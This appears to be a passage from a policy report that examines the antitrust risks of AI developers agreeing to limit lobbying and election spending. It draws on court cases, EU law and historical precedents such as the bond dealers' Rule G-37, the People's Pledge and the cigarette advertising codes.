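In all three cases the silence also helped keep a competitor or a product out of the market, so they don't settle how a court would treat silence that had no such effect. In each case the government was also deciding whether one particular firm would get or keep a patent or permit, whereas a general AI law applies to every developer and its effects depend on the legislators who pass it.

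A promise by OpenAI and Anthropic not to challenge each other's Pentagon contracts would be much closer to these cases, and it would be bid rigging if it also kept either firm from bidding. If Congress created an agency that could block models from release, as Anthropic wants, a promise between developers not to object to each other's licence applications would closely resemble Charleston.

### Is influence spending commerce or politics?

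Some courts have held that political conduct falls outside the Sherman Act even when it costs businesses money. In the late 1970s the National Organization for Women (NOW) urged groups not to hold conventions in states that had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment. Missouri lost convention business and sued. An appeals court ruled for NOW in 1980, two to one, because the boycott had a political aim and the boycotters did not compete with the businesses it hurt. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), a state-law case, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the peaceful parts of a Black community's boycott of white merchants in Mississippi.

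AI developers would have trouble comparing their agreement to the civil rights boycott protected in *Claiborne*, because they compete with each other and the main reason for the agreement is to save them money. In *Trial Lawyers*, the Supreme Court distinguished *Claiborne* on the ground that the lawyers stood to profit from their boycott. However, those lawyers withheld their services from a customer, while developers who limited their lobbying would still sell AI to anyone who wanted it. The developers would be limiting political activity, which *Noerr* placed outside the Sherman Act.

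If a court did treat influence spending as a form of commercial competition, the economic case for a pact would count against it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had barred its members from discussing fees with a client who had not yet chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", and held that a defendant may show that an agreement helps competition but not that competition is a bad thing. AI developers would therefore have to argue that their pact doesn't harm competition. They could not defend it by saying that their rivalry in Washington was wasteful, or that democracy would be healthier with less of their money.

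*California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999) suggests that a court would at least hear that argument in full. A dentists' association had restricted advertisements about discounts and quality, and the FTC condemned the rules after a brief look. The Supreme Court voted five to four to send the case back because it was not obvious that the rules harmed patients, and the association eventually won. The effects of a limit on political spending are even less obvious, so a plaintiff would probably have to prove them.

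### How the risk depends on the design

The table rates versions of a pact by how closely they resemble agreements that courts have found illegal. The ratings are a judgement, because no court has considered any of these promises.

| Promise | Nearest comparison | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on election spending, product advertising excluded | The NOW boycott; the firms buy a tiny share of political advertising | Low |
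| Cap on each firm's total lobbying | *Law v. NCAA*, but lobbyists have many other clients | Low to moderate |
| No lobbying by either firm on a named general bill | No close case | Moderate |
| No opposition to a bill that favours the rival | *Singer*, if the bill shuts out competitors | Moderate to high |
| No opposition to a rival's contract or licence | The Charleston hospital; bid rigging | High |
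| Agreed fees for lobbyists, or no hiring of a rival's lobbyists | The sugar refiners | High |
| Exchange of past spending totals | Lobbying reports already publish them | Very low |
| Exchange of future budgets by subject | *Container Corporation* | Moderate |

In a 1969 case, makers of cardboard boxes had given each other their latest prices on request. The Supreme Court held that the exchange was unlawful because it tended to keep prices stable. Lobbying budgets are less sensitive than prices, but if a firm shared its plan to lobby heavily on defence procurement next year, a rival would learn which contracts it was after.

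An outside auditor who kept the figures private would avoid most of this. The design resembles a safe harbour for health care surveys that the Justice Department and FTC used for many years and withdrew in 2023. The safe harbour required a third party to run the survey, data at least three months old and at least five participants, none accounting for more than 25 percent of any figure. Two AI developers could not have met the last two conditions, and each could work out the other's number from the total. They could easily meet the age condition by comparing only past quarters.

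A moderate legal risk may be enough to deter companies from a pact that saves little. Halving OpenAI's spending on registered lobbying, for example, would save about $2.4 million a year at its mid-2026 rate. If a lawsuit cost $10 million to defend, one suit would use up about four years of savings even if OpenAI won. Election spending is a better candidate for an agreement because the legal risk is lower and the sums are larger. Anthropic could have saved $10 million by halving one of its gifts to Public First Action.

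### What the antitrust agencies have said

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration among competitors. These included a "safety zone" for rivals who together had no more than 20 percent of any affected market, unless their agreement was illegal per se. A pact among the six firms in Issue One's count would probably have fallen within that zone in the market for lobbying services. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they were out of date. Felstead notes that Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

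Early in 2026 the two agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents asked for protection for joint work on AI safety. *The Prompt* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, reports that the agencies were still working on an update in July. In November, antitrust experts whom the Chamber consulted were still asking for guidance. New guidelines may well address joint safety work, but there is no sign that anyone has asked for them to cover influence spending.

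Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe their plan, and the department publishes a reply stating whether it currently intends to challenge it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. A cap on lobbying seems well suited to this procedure because its terms would fit on a page and would not need to include trade secrets. But a favourable letter would not bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and the department could change its position.

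State enforcement is a real possibility. The Justice Department settled its monopoly case against the concert company Live Nation in early 2026, but a group of states carried on and won a jury verdict in April. In Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), the department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, was open to "creative solutions" for AI companies but wanted to keep "cracking down on unlawful collaborations". He declined to discuss reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese firms from copying their models, and said only that the department was monitoring the industry. He did not mention influence spending. His remarks give a firm some reason to ask for a letter but do not justify going ahead without one.

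### The debate about pausing AI development

Lawyers have spent much more time on whether AI developers may agree to slow down or pause their work than on whether they may agree to limit influence spending. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a formal pause could be illegal per se, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model failed a safety test would stop work on it, and its rivals would stop work on similar models until someone had fixed the problem. Felstead thinks the antitrust risk is small if each firm decides for itself, large if the firms sign a contract with each other, and somewhere in between if they sign separate contracts with a shared auditor.

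A spending pact is much safer than a pause, because the firms could still build and sell whatever they like. But two of Felstead's points about a pause also apply to a spending pact. First, the commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause work are also the best evidence that an agreement exists. A spending cap's deposits and auditor would be the same kind of evidence. Second, Felstead thinks the prospect of years in court, triple damages and suits by state attorneys general would deter a company's lawyers, even if the company would probably win.

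On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI company owned by SpaceX, in federal court in California. They allege that the four firms agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable, and ask for triple damages and an order against the agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no internal documents and relies almost entirely on public statements. The complaint treats an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei as an offer and his rivals' favourable replies as acceptance.

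If that theory succeeds, a chief executive who publicly urged rivals to spend less on politics, and got their public agreement, could face a similar claim. The plaintiffs would still need to show harm, and they could not cite a slower product as evidence of harm from limits on influence spending.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. But they also cite Amodei's call for a waiver as evidence that the firms knew coordination was legally risky. If firms asked for a ruling on a spending pact and signed it before getting an answer, plaintiffs could make the same argument against them.

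Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption for AI. Several said that the rule of reason can handle genuine safety work and that business review letters would help. One warned that *Professional Engineers* may prevent judges from weighing safety against competition at all, and another pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

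### What the companies asked for in autumn 2026

In his essay, published on September 12, Amodei said the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. By October the request had apparently grown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Nobody in these accounts asked for permission to limit influence spending.

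The requests drew opposition. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption while lobbying for new rules, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Outside the administration, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. A promise to lobby less might arouse less suspicion, because it is hard to mistake for an attempt to write the rules. But officials might suspect the firms of paying each other to keep quiet.

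Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. According to the lawsuit filed the next day, Congress had enacted no exemption.

The accord that President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed on September 29 does not appear to limit influence spending or to mention antitrust. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to it. The reported commitments include internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee at each company to review the auditor's findings. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the steps as voluntary, and Trump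 called the accord "morally binding".

A president's approval wouldn't protect the signatories. In the 1940 case *United States v. Socony-Vacuum*, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to prop up petrol prices and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that officials' approval gives no immunity unless Congress has authorised it.

Congress has relaxed antitrust law for some kinds of cooperation, but none of these exceptions fits a spending pact. One statute guarantees that joint research ventures are judged under the rule of reason and can limit plaintiffs to their actual losses, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats. The Defense Production Act has given firms a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out government-sponsored agreements for national defence. Congress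 could pass a similar exemption for spending pacts. The exemption would not run into the First Amendment cases that block legal caps, because it would permit restraint without requiring it. But Hawley's reaction suggests the votes would be hard to find.

### European Union law

A pact that covered lobbying in Brussels would also have to comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101 bans agreements between companies that restrict competition, by their nature or in their effects, unless they bring benefits that consumers share. Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Based on Meta's 2024 revenue, its maximum fine would be about $16 billion, more than 600 times what it spent on US federal lobbying in 2025.

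EU judges have sometimes given more weight to public aims than American judges have. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice accepted a Dutch rule that kept lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants, because it served the proper practice of law. Developers could try to defend a spending pact similarly, by arguing that it would make politics cleaner. But in 2023 the court confined this defence to agreements that are not anticompetitive by nature, so it would not cover a pact that also divided up customers or contracts.

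## Agreements to limit political money in other fields

Rivals in other fields have held back political money or political attacks, and no antitrust case seems to have followed. Their experience shows how well restraint holds when a breach brings only a rival's anger or a bad headline, compared with when a third party imposes a penalty.

### Municipal bond underwriters

States, cities and other public bodies borrow by selling municipal bonds. Securities firms called underwriters buy the bonds and resell them to investors. A government can choose its underwriter through sealed bids or by negotiation. By 1993 about 80 percent of the business was negotiated, worth more than $250 billion that year, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 1994), which regulates American securities markets.

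An official who negotiates a bond sale with a firm can also ask it for a campaign contribution, a practice the industry called "pay to play". These contributions didn't increase the number of bonds to sell, so each firm gave mainly to avoid losing business to the others.

In the spring of 1993, scandals broke in New Jersey and New York City, and two congressmen, John Dingell and Edward Markey, asked regulators to act. That August the Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board (MSRB), the industry's own rule-maker, proposed to bar gifts meant to win business. The proposal confused many in the market. Officials kept asking for money, and many firms read the proposal loosely and kept giving, according to American Banker's *Tide turns on PSA's call for moratorium*. A trade association asked its members to stop giving until the rule was final, and by mid-October most of the major underwriters had agreed.

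Frank Zarb, who ran the brokerage Smith Barney Shearson, spent a year trying to get rival executives to agree to stop making political donations. He had the support of Arthur Levitt, the new chairman of the SEC. On October 18, 1993, 17 firms, including Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley, announced a voluntary ban on donations. American Banker's *Wall Street agrees to self-imposed ban on donations* put the firms' share of underwriting at roughly 75 percent.

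Zarb's earlier draft would have banned only gifts that appeared to be attempts to influence the choice of underwriter. Some executives objected that firms could get around the ban, so the final text, the *Statement of Initiative Regarding Political Contributions to State and Local Officials/Candidates* (1993), set a simpler rule. The firms, their political action committees, their municipal finance staff and their senior managers would not make state or local political gifts or ask others to make them. Other employees and affiliated companies could still give, as long as they weren't trying to win bond business.

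The statement did not provide for a monitor or penalties, and each firm promised to write its own policies. The pressure came from Levitt, who said the SEC would watch closely and had asked Markey to give the industry a few months to reform before Congress stepped in.

The ban worked, but not completely. American Banker's *An excellent snapshot* reported that gifts from bond dealers to Illinois governor Jim Edgar began to dry up. But American Banker's *Signs say bumpy road ahead* reported that four executives connected to the signatories had joined a fundraising committee for New York's state comptroller. One of them, Richard Jenrette, had also recently given money. His spokeswoman said this was allowed because he chaired the signatory's parent company and did not work in its bond division.

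Some officials tried to punish the firms for stopping. The Florida Association of Counties urged its members to boycott all 17. More underwriters still joined, and American Banker's *Nine more underwriters join Wall Street in voluntary gift ban* counted 51. The SEC called their efforts laudable but "only a first step", since firms that hadn't signed could keep giving.

#### Rule G-37

The next step was Rule G-37, which the MSRB wrote and the SEC approved in April 1994, six months after the pact. The rule allows political contributions, but if a firm or one of its municipal finance professionals gives to an official who can influence the choice of underwriter, the firm may not do negotiated business with that official's government for two years. Professionals may, without triggering the ban, give up to $250 per election to a candidate they can vote for. Firms must report their contributions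 and their bond business every quarter. If an employee makes a contribution that triggers the ban and then changes jobs, the ban applies to both the old employer and the new one.

The penalty is far larger than the gift. Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year from negotiated sales in one state. A $1,000 gift to the governor would cost it $2 million, or $2,000 for every dollar given. Even if regulators caught only one such gift in a hundred, the expected cost would be $20 per dollar. That is more than the $5.25 per dollar that was enough to deter cheating in the earlier example of a $4 million cap, where a breach was certain to be discovered.

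A.G. Edwards, one of the original 17 firms, triggered the rule's ban on business when its chief executive gave to George W. Bush in Texas. The $250 exception did not apply because the executive lived in St. Louis and couldn't vote for Bush. The Bond Buyer's *A.G. Edwards CEO Trips G-37 Ban By Giving to Bush* reported that the firm accepted the ban while it was trying to expand in Houston.

William Blount, a bond dealer and the chairman of Alabama's Democratic Party, challenged the rule in *Blount v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1995). The MSRB argued that the rule was private and that the First Amendment therefore didn't apply. The appeals court disagreed. It held that the rule operated "not as a private compact among brokers and dealers but as federal law", because a dealer who broke it could lose the licence to trade and then face criminal penalties for trading without one. The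 First Amendment wouldn't apply to a pact among AI developers, because it would be private, but no one could take away a developer's licence for breaking it.

The court nevertheless upheld the rule because it applied only to firms and officials with a direct business relationship, and only for a short time. The court also explained why dealers had not ended the practice themselves. A firm that stopped paying alone would be less likely to get business and might face a boycott, and the politicians who could have changed the law were receiving the money.

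Martha Mahan Haines, who was working in Chicago at the time, recalled that investment bankers "fought" the rule "tooth and nail" and then "discovered they loved it", because it saved them tens of millions of dollars and gave them an excuse to refuse politicians. Her interview appears in the SEC Historical Society's *Pay to Play*. It is one person's recollection, but it is the clearest testimony from any of these cases that rivals can gain from being made to spend less.

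#### Consultants

The 1993 pact did not cover the consultants whom firms hired to win business through their contacts with officials. By 1996 dealers were sending political money through consultants, lawyers and relatives. The MSRB responded with Rule G-38, which at first required firms only to disclose which consultants they had hired, what they paid them and what the consultants gave to politicians.

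Disclosure didn't stop the practice, and by 2004 the MSRB saw "significant increases" in the number of consultants, their pay and their reported political gifts (Federal Register, 2005). It proposed to ban firms from paying any outsider to solicit bond business. Senator Rick Santorum objected that consultants helped dealers without a local office compete, but the SEC (2005) decided that the benefits of a ban outweighed that loss. The ban took effect on August 29, 2005, almost twelve years after the pact left the gap.

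Dealers also gave money to campaigns asking voters to approve new bonds, and the MSRB later required them to disclose more about those gifts. The rule has never covered independent spending. In 1994, sixteen years before the first super PACs, the SEC cited this as a reason the rule was not too broad.

Rule G-37 is still in force for bond dealers, but in September 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal its similar pay-to-play rule for investment advisers. Commissioner Hester Peirce says the adviser rule was modelled largely on G-37, and in *SEC Commissioner Peirce Discusses Proposed Rescission of Pay-to-Play Rule* she argues that it effectively restricts political speech. The adviser rule remains in effect unless the SEC adopts the proposal, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Investment Adviser Pay-to-Play Rule* (2026). Repeal wouldn't change G-37, but it would make G-37 harder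 to defend.

### The People's Pledge

By late 2011 outside groups were attacking both main candidates for a US Senate seat in Massachusetts, the Republican incumbent, Scott Brown, and his Democratic challenger, Elizabeth Warren. In January 2012 the two signed an agreement they called the People's Pledge. If an outside group ran a television, radio or online advertisement praising one candidate or attacking the other, the candidate who benefited would pay half its cost to a charity of the opponent's choice.

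Neither campaign controlled these groups, so the pledge made their help costly to the candidate they favoured. It needed no auditor because advertisements are public and each campaign had a strong incentive to report the ones that hurt it.

Brown paid twice that spring, about $1,000 after a small committee bought online advertisements for him and about $34,500 after the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry association, praised him on the radio. Large groups stayed off the air until election day in November, when the agreement expired and Warren won.

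A penalty of 50 cents on the dollar could have done this because US law lets candidates buy airtime at a station's lowest rate in the weeks before an election, while outside groups pay whatever the station can get. If a group spent $100,000 on advertisements for Brown, his campaign would lose $50,000. If the group paid twice as much as Brown for the same airtime, that $50,000 would have bought him as much advertising as the group's $100,000 did. If it paid three times as much, its help would leave him worse off. Each payment also produced news stories about a broken promise.

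Common Cause, a group that campaigns for tighter rules on political money, compared the race with three other close Senate contests that year. Outside groups accounted for about 9 percent of spending in Massachusetts, compared with 47 percent in Ohio, 62 percent in Virginia and 64 percent in Wisconsin. About a third of the advertisements in Massachusetts were negative, compared with more than four-fifths in the other three states. The comparison group is small, and candidates willing to sign such a pledge may differ from those who aren't, but the gap is so large that the pledge probably caused much of it.

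Even with the pledge, Brown and Warren spent more than $70 million between them, which made theirs one of the most expensive Senate races of the year. The pledge did not cover mail, telephone calls or canvassing. Steven Law, who ran the conservative super PAC American Crossroads, complained that this favoured Warren, because unions could still campaign for her in those ways.

Most later candidates who received the same offer refused. Markey, the congressman who had pressed the SEC about bond dealers, signed a version with Stephen Lynch for a Democratic Senate primary in 2013, but the Republican nominee, Gabriel Gomez, turned it down for the general election. In 2014 Brown ran for the Senate in New Hampshire and refused his opponent Jeanne Shaheen's offer of the pledge. Conservative groups had already been attacking her for months. In 2020 Markey declined to sign the original version with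 his primary challenger, Joseph Kennedy, because he wanted progressive groups to be able to support him.

Brown and Markey each signed such an agreement once and later refused when outside groups seemed likely to help them. Their refusals are another example of unequal stakes, because a ban on outside advertising takes more from the candidate who expects more of it. An incumbent or well-known challenger usually knows who that is. In 2012, by contrast, Brown and Warren could both raise tens of millions of dollars themselves, and neither could be sure whom outside groups would help more.

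The 2026 New York primary illustrates how the pledge might affect AI money. Under the 2012 terms, each candidate would have owed half of what outside groups spent on his side, about $9 million for Micah Lasher and $10 million for Alex Bores. Few House campaigns could pay that, so either the groups would have stayed out or the candidates would have abandoned the agreement. A group that wanted only to defeat Bores might also have spent the money anyway and let Lasher pay.

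### Microsoft and Google

For years Microsoft and Google fought each other through courts and regulators. Microsoft complained to the European Commission about Google's search business in 2011 and supported industry groups that campaigned against Google. Google complained to the Commission about Microsoft's use of patents in 2012. In September 2015, under new chief executives, they settled about 20 patent lawsuits in the United States and Germany. In April 2016 they agreed to withdraw their regulatory complaints against each other worldwide.

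The companies never published the terms. According to press reports, they agreed to take disputes to each other, and to senior executives if necessary, before going to a regulator. The agreement ran for five years. Neither company disclosed any penalty for a breach, but each knew that the other could start complaining again. Each could also expect to learn of a formal complaint fairly soon, since regulators normally put the accusations to the accused company. Either could have briefed officials privately or worked through a trade group with much less risk of discovery.

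The truce between Google and Microsoft covered attacks but did not limit spending. Google's reported federal lobbying rose from about $17 million in 2015 to more than $21 million in 2018, and Microsoft's rose slightly. Both companies had many other reasons to lobby, but a similar truce between AI developers may not cut their budgets either. The truce may still have saved legal fees and executives' time, though no public record shows such savings.

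The agreement between Google and Microsoft broke down in public before it expired. In early 2021, Australia was about to make large platforms pay news publishers, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. Microsoft endorsed the law and offered Bing as a replacement. In March, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported a similar idea before a committee of the US Congress, and Google accused Microsoft of "naked corporate opportunism". The companies let the agreement lapse in April.

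Microsoft's temptation to break the truce had grown since 2016. By 2021 the US government and dozens of states were suing Google, and legislators in several countries were writing rules that would restrict Google more than Microsoft. Microsoft stood to gain more from helping them than it had when the truce began, while the threat of retaliation from Google had not grown as much. In the repeated contest described earlier, a pact is most likely to break under these conditions.

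After the truce, Google and Microsoft went back to fighting each other. In 2024 Google complained to the European Commission about Microsoft's cloud licensing terms, and Microsoft accused Google of secretly organising a lobbying group to attack it. Google withdrew the complaint in 2025, after the Commission began its own inquiries into the cloud market.

### Political gifts after January 6, 2021

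On January 6, 2021, a crowd of President Trump's supporters broke into the US Capitol while Congress was certifying Joe Biden's election. That night 147 Republican members of Congress voted to reject some of the results. Within days, large companies began to announce that their political action committees would suspend some or all donations. Marriott, AT&T and Amazon suspended donations to the 147. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Google and others paused all their committees' donations to both parties.

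Each company decided for itself, and none made its promise depend on what its competitors did. Most did not say how long they would wait. Committees must report their gifts to the Federal Election Commission, so journalists and watchdog groups could check every company's record within weeks or months. Companies that went back on their promises faced only bad publicity.

Some committees started giving to the 147 objectors again that spring. Citigroup said in June that it would consider candidates case by case, while JPMorgan resumed giving but excluded the objectors until after the 2022 elections. By the first anniversary of the attack, the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington had counted more than 700 companies and industry groups that gave about $18 million to the objectors or to party committees that supported them. The count of donors includes many that had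 never promised to stop, so it overstates how many broke a pledge.

Publicity changed one company's behaviour for a time. Toyota gave $55,000 to 37 of the objectors in the first months of 2021, more than any other company, and at first defended the gifts. It stopped in July after critics began an advertising campaign against it, and reportedly started again the next year. Microsoft set a clearer limit, saying in February 2021 that it would not give to any objector until after the 2022 elections, and it seems to have kept its word.

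The companies had little reason to keep their suspensions in place. The objectors included about two-thirds of House Republicans and their leader, Kevin McCarthy, and Republicans were likely to win the House in 2022, as they did. The suspensions also saved little money. A committee may give a candidate $5,000 for a primary and $5,000 for a general election, so even a company that had planned to give the maximum to all 147 objectors would have saved less than $1.5 million over two years. Companies could also keep giving to party committees and trade associations without breaking the literal terms of a suspension.

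### What made restraint last

The table compares the cases on the points that matter most for keeping a promise. The bond dealers' pact and the rule that replaced it have separate rows because their penalties were so different.

| Case | Who could see a breach | What a breach cost | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters' pact | Readers of state and local campaign filings | Nothing fixed, but the SEC was watching | Six months, until Rule G-37 |
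| Rule G-37 | Regulators, through quarterly reports | Two years of negotiated business | Since 1994 |
| People's Pledge | Anyone who saw the advertisement | Half the cost of the advertisement | Nine months, until the election |
| Microsoft and Google | Mainly the two companies | Renewed complaints from the rival | Five years, less a public quarrel at the end |
| 2021 suspensions | Readers of federal campaign filings | Bad publicity | A few months to two years |

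Public disclosure alone did not make promises last. Anyone could look up a company's political gifts in 2021, yet many companies resumed giving within months. Rule G-37 and the People's Pledge both set a definite penalty for a breach, which applied whether or not a rival was willing to resume its own spending. The underwriters' pact had no such penalty, but its members expected a binding rule within months. Nobody knows whether the pact would have lasted for years without one.

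The parties' control over the money mattered more than their number. Fifty-one bond firms could sign because each firm's management could order its municipal staff to stop giving. Microsoft and Google could each decide whether to file a complaint. Brown and Warren had no control over outside groups, so they needed a penalty that a group wanting to help either candidate would avoid triggering. AI developers similarly lack control over Leading the Future, whose largest donors are individuals and an investment firm.

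Donors to the AI networks also have different motives. Bond dealers gave because officials expected them to, and few would have missed the practice once their competitors stopped too. Companies that suspended gifts in 2021 were mostly buying access, and they began to want it back as soon as the anger faded. The AI donors want particular laws, and some believe those laws will decide whether AI is safe or whether the United States stays ahead of China. They are more like Markey in 2020, who would not give up allies he agreed with. Because they want to spend, an excuse to stop is of little use to them.

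A promise by AI developers not to attack each other would most resemble the Microsoft–Google truce. Such a promise suits companies that control their own lobbying and whose chief executives can raise disputes with each other directly. But the Microsoft–Google truce lasted while neither company expected a government to give it a decisive advantage, and AI developers are arguing over federal rules that could give some of them one.

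Bond underwriting is a less useful model for election money than its long record suggests. Federal agencies buy AI, and Congress could bar a developer from negotiated contracts for two years if its executives gave to an official who influenced the award. That would go further than current law, which stops a federal contractor from giving to federal candidates but lets its executives give their own money. But it would not affect gifts to super PACs or advocacy nonprofits, where almost all the AI election money has gone. To cover those, Congress would have to treat a gift to a group that is legally independent of candidates as a gift to the official, and the courts have mostly refused to do that since 2010.

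## Agreements to limit advertising: cigarettes and spirits

Estimates for cigarettes, soft drinks and cereals suggest that advertising mainly affects which brand people buy, and has little effect on whether they buy the product at all. If Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds both bought more television time, each might end the year with the same market share and a larger bill. Rivals could therefore gain if they all advertised less, just as firms in a lobbying contest could gain if they all lobbied less. American cigarette makers and distillers both tried to limit their advertising.

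### Early cigarette truces

In 1953 and 1954, as medical studies linked smoking to lung cancer, several cigarette makers advertised their own brands as safer. The advertisements reminded smokers of the danger, and sales per person fell by 2.8 percent in the first year and 6.1 percent in the second. According to an FTC history of cigarette advertising, the commission persuaded almost the whole industry to drop health claims by the autumn of 1954. Sales recovered strongly in 1955.

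The companies then competed on advertised tar and nicotine figures until February 1960, when the commission negotiated an industry-wide agreement to stop advertising them. Brown & Williamson and Liggett & Myers had recently launched low-tar brands and lost their main selling point. One advertiser compared the agreement to building a better mousetrap and hearing that "you can't mention mice or traps". The two largest companies, Reynolds and American Tobacco, had never advertised the figures, so they gave up nothing.

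Competition had been lowering the tar in cigarettes. *Reader's Digest* estimated that tar fell 60 percent between 1957 and 1960, though later analysts thought it fell by about a third. After the truce, the tar in filter cigarettes barely changed until 1968. Smokers probably lost less from this than it seems, because many people inhale more deeply when they smoke low-tar cigarettes. Still, the truce gave companies less reason to develop better filters. A pact that kept AI developers from publicising their safety records could similarly give them less reason to improve safety.

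### The 1964 code

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, and the FTC proposed to require health warnings in cigarette advertisements. That spring nine manufacturers announced a Cigarette Advertising Code. It barred advertisements aimed at people under 21, models who looked younger than 25, endorsements by athletes, and health claims without scientific support. The companies appointed Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, to administer it. He could veto any advertisement and fine a company up to $100,000 for each violation. The code restricted the content of advertisements but did not limit the companies' spending on them, which totaled about $200 million a year.

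The companies were worried about antitrust law. According to Time magazine, they began discussing the code only after they had "discreetly checked with the Justice Department to win antitrust immunity". By another account, the industry's lawyers raised the question and the companies went ahead before getting a clear answer. The department could at most have said that it did not plan to sue. No antitrust case against the code seems to have followed.

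The code may have helped the companies in Congress. In 1965 Congress required a warning on cigarette packets but barred the FTC for four years from requiring one in advertisements.

The code began to lose members within a year of that law. In 1966 the FTC reversed itself and began to encourage tar and nicotine advertising, but the code still restricted it. Lorillard, whose Kent brand had suffered under the restrictions, was about to launch a new low-tar brand and immediately told Meyner that it no longer considered itself bound. He persuaded the other eight companies to stay, but American Tobacco, which by then had low-tar brands, soon left.

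Lorillard's exit shows a weakness in penalties like Meyner's. The $100,000 fine applied only to members that broke the code, so Lorillard could avoid it by leaving. If AI developers backed a spending pact with deposits, they would need to hold each firm's deposit for some time after it gave notice. Otherwise a firm could resign, take its deposit back and start spending.

The companies that stayed did not enforce the code for long. Richards, Tye and Fischer conclude in *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States* that the industry quietly dismantled the enforcement provisions soon after adopting them and left them out of the 1990 version. They found that companies regularly violated the code's main provisions over 32 years, while the industry cited the code as a reason for governments not to regulate its marketing. Critics of a pact among AI developers fear that it would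 also go unenforced and be used to argue against regulation.

### The offer to leave television

In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, ordered stations that carried cigarette commercials to give free airtime to anti-smoking messages. In early 1969 it voted six to one to back a ban on cigarette commercials on television and radio, according to Time's *The Rising Battle over Cigarette Advertising*. The FCC's notice invited Congress, which would make the final decision, to consider the proposal.

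That July, Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that all nine manufacturers were ready to stop advertising on television and radio. They would stop at the end of the year if broadcasters agreed, and otherwise by September 1970, when their contracts ended. They also asked for protection from antitrust suits because, according to Time's *Tobacco*, they feared that broadcasters would accuse them of collusion and sue for triple damages. Broadcasters, who took in about $225 million a year from cigarette commercials, had proposed a three-year phase-out, and their trade association promised to fight any antitrust exemption.

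The companies had more reason for their fear than AI developers would have for a similar one. Tobacco companies were among television's largest customers, so stations could have proved a large loss. Lobbyists would struggle to prove one, because AI developers pay only a tiny share of their fees.

Congress passed a ban instead of an exemption, and commercials ended on January 2, 1971. The law replaced the companies' promise, so they had no agreement to defend in court and none of them could gain by cheating. West Germany also removed cigarette advertising from television and radio by law, in 1974. According to *Inhaling Democracy*, a history of cigarette advertising there, a 1969 industry memo recorded that manufacturers would give up television if the pressure for legislation became too great.

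The American companies may also have expected to benefit. Time suggested that they wanted to end expensive competition on television and the anti-smoking messages that came with it. Mother Jones claims that Cullman also expected the ban to keep out new competitors, because launching a brand without television would cost too much. Cullman's private reasoning is hard to check, but research on the ban gives the claim some support.

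### What happened after the ban

The ban saved the companies money for a few years. The table shows the FTC's annual totals for cigarette advertising and promotion, with the second row adjusted for consumer prices.

| Millions of dollars | 1970 | 1971 | 1973 | 1974 | 1975 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending that year | 361 | 252 | 248 | 307 | 491 | 639 |
| In 1970 prices | 361 | 241 | 216 | 241 | 354 | 436 |

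Cigarette companies spent about $217 million on television and radio advertising in 1970. Their total advertising spending fell by only $109 million in 1971, so they moved about half of their broadcasting money to magazines, billboards and other channels within a year. By 1976 they were spending more than before the broadcast ban, even after adjusting for inflation.

*The impact of advertising regulation on industry*, an article in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, tries to explain the recovery with a model in which companies adjust their advertising over many years. It attributes 74 percent of the increase after the ban to how competition in the industry developed and 26 percent to learning, presumably about how best to use the remaining channels.

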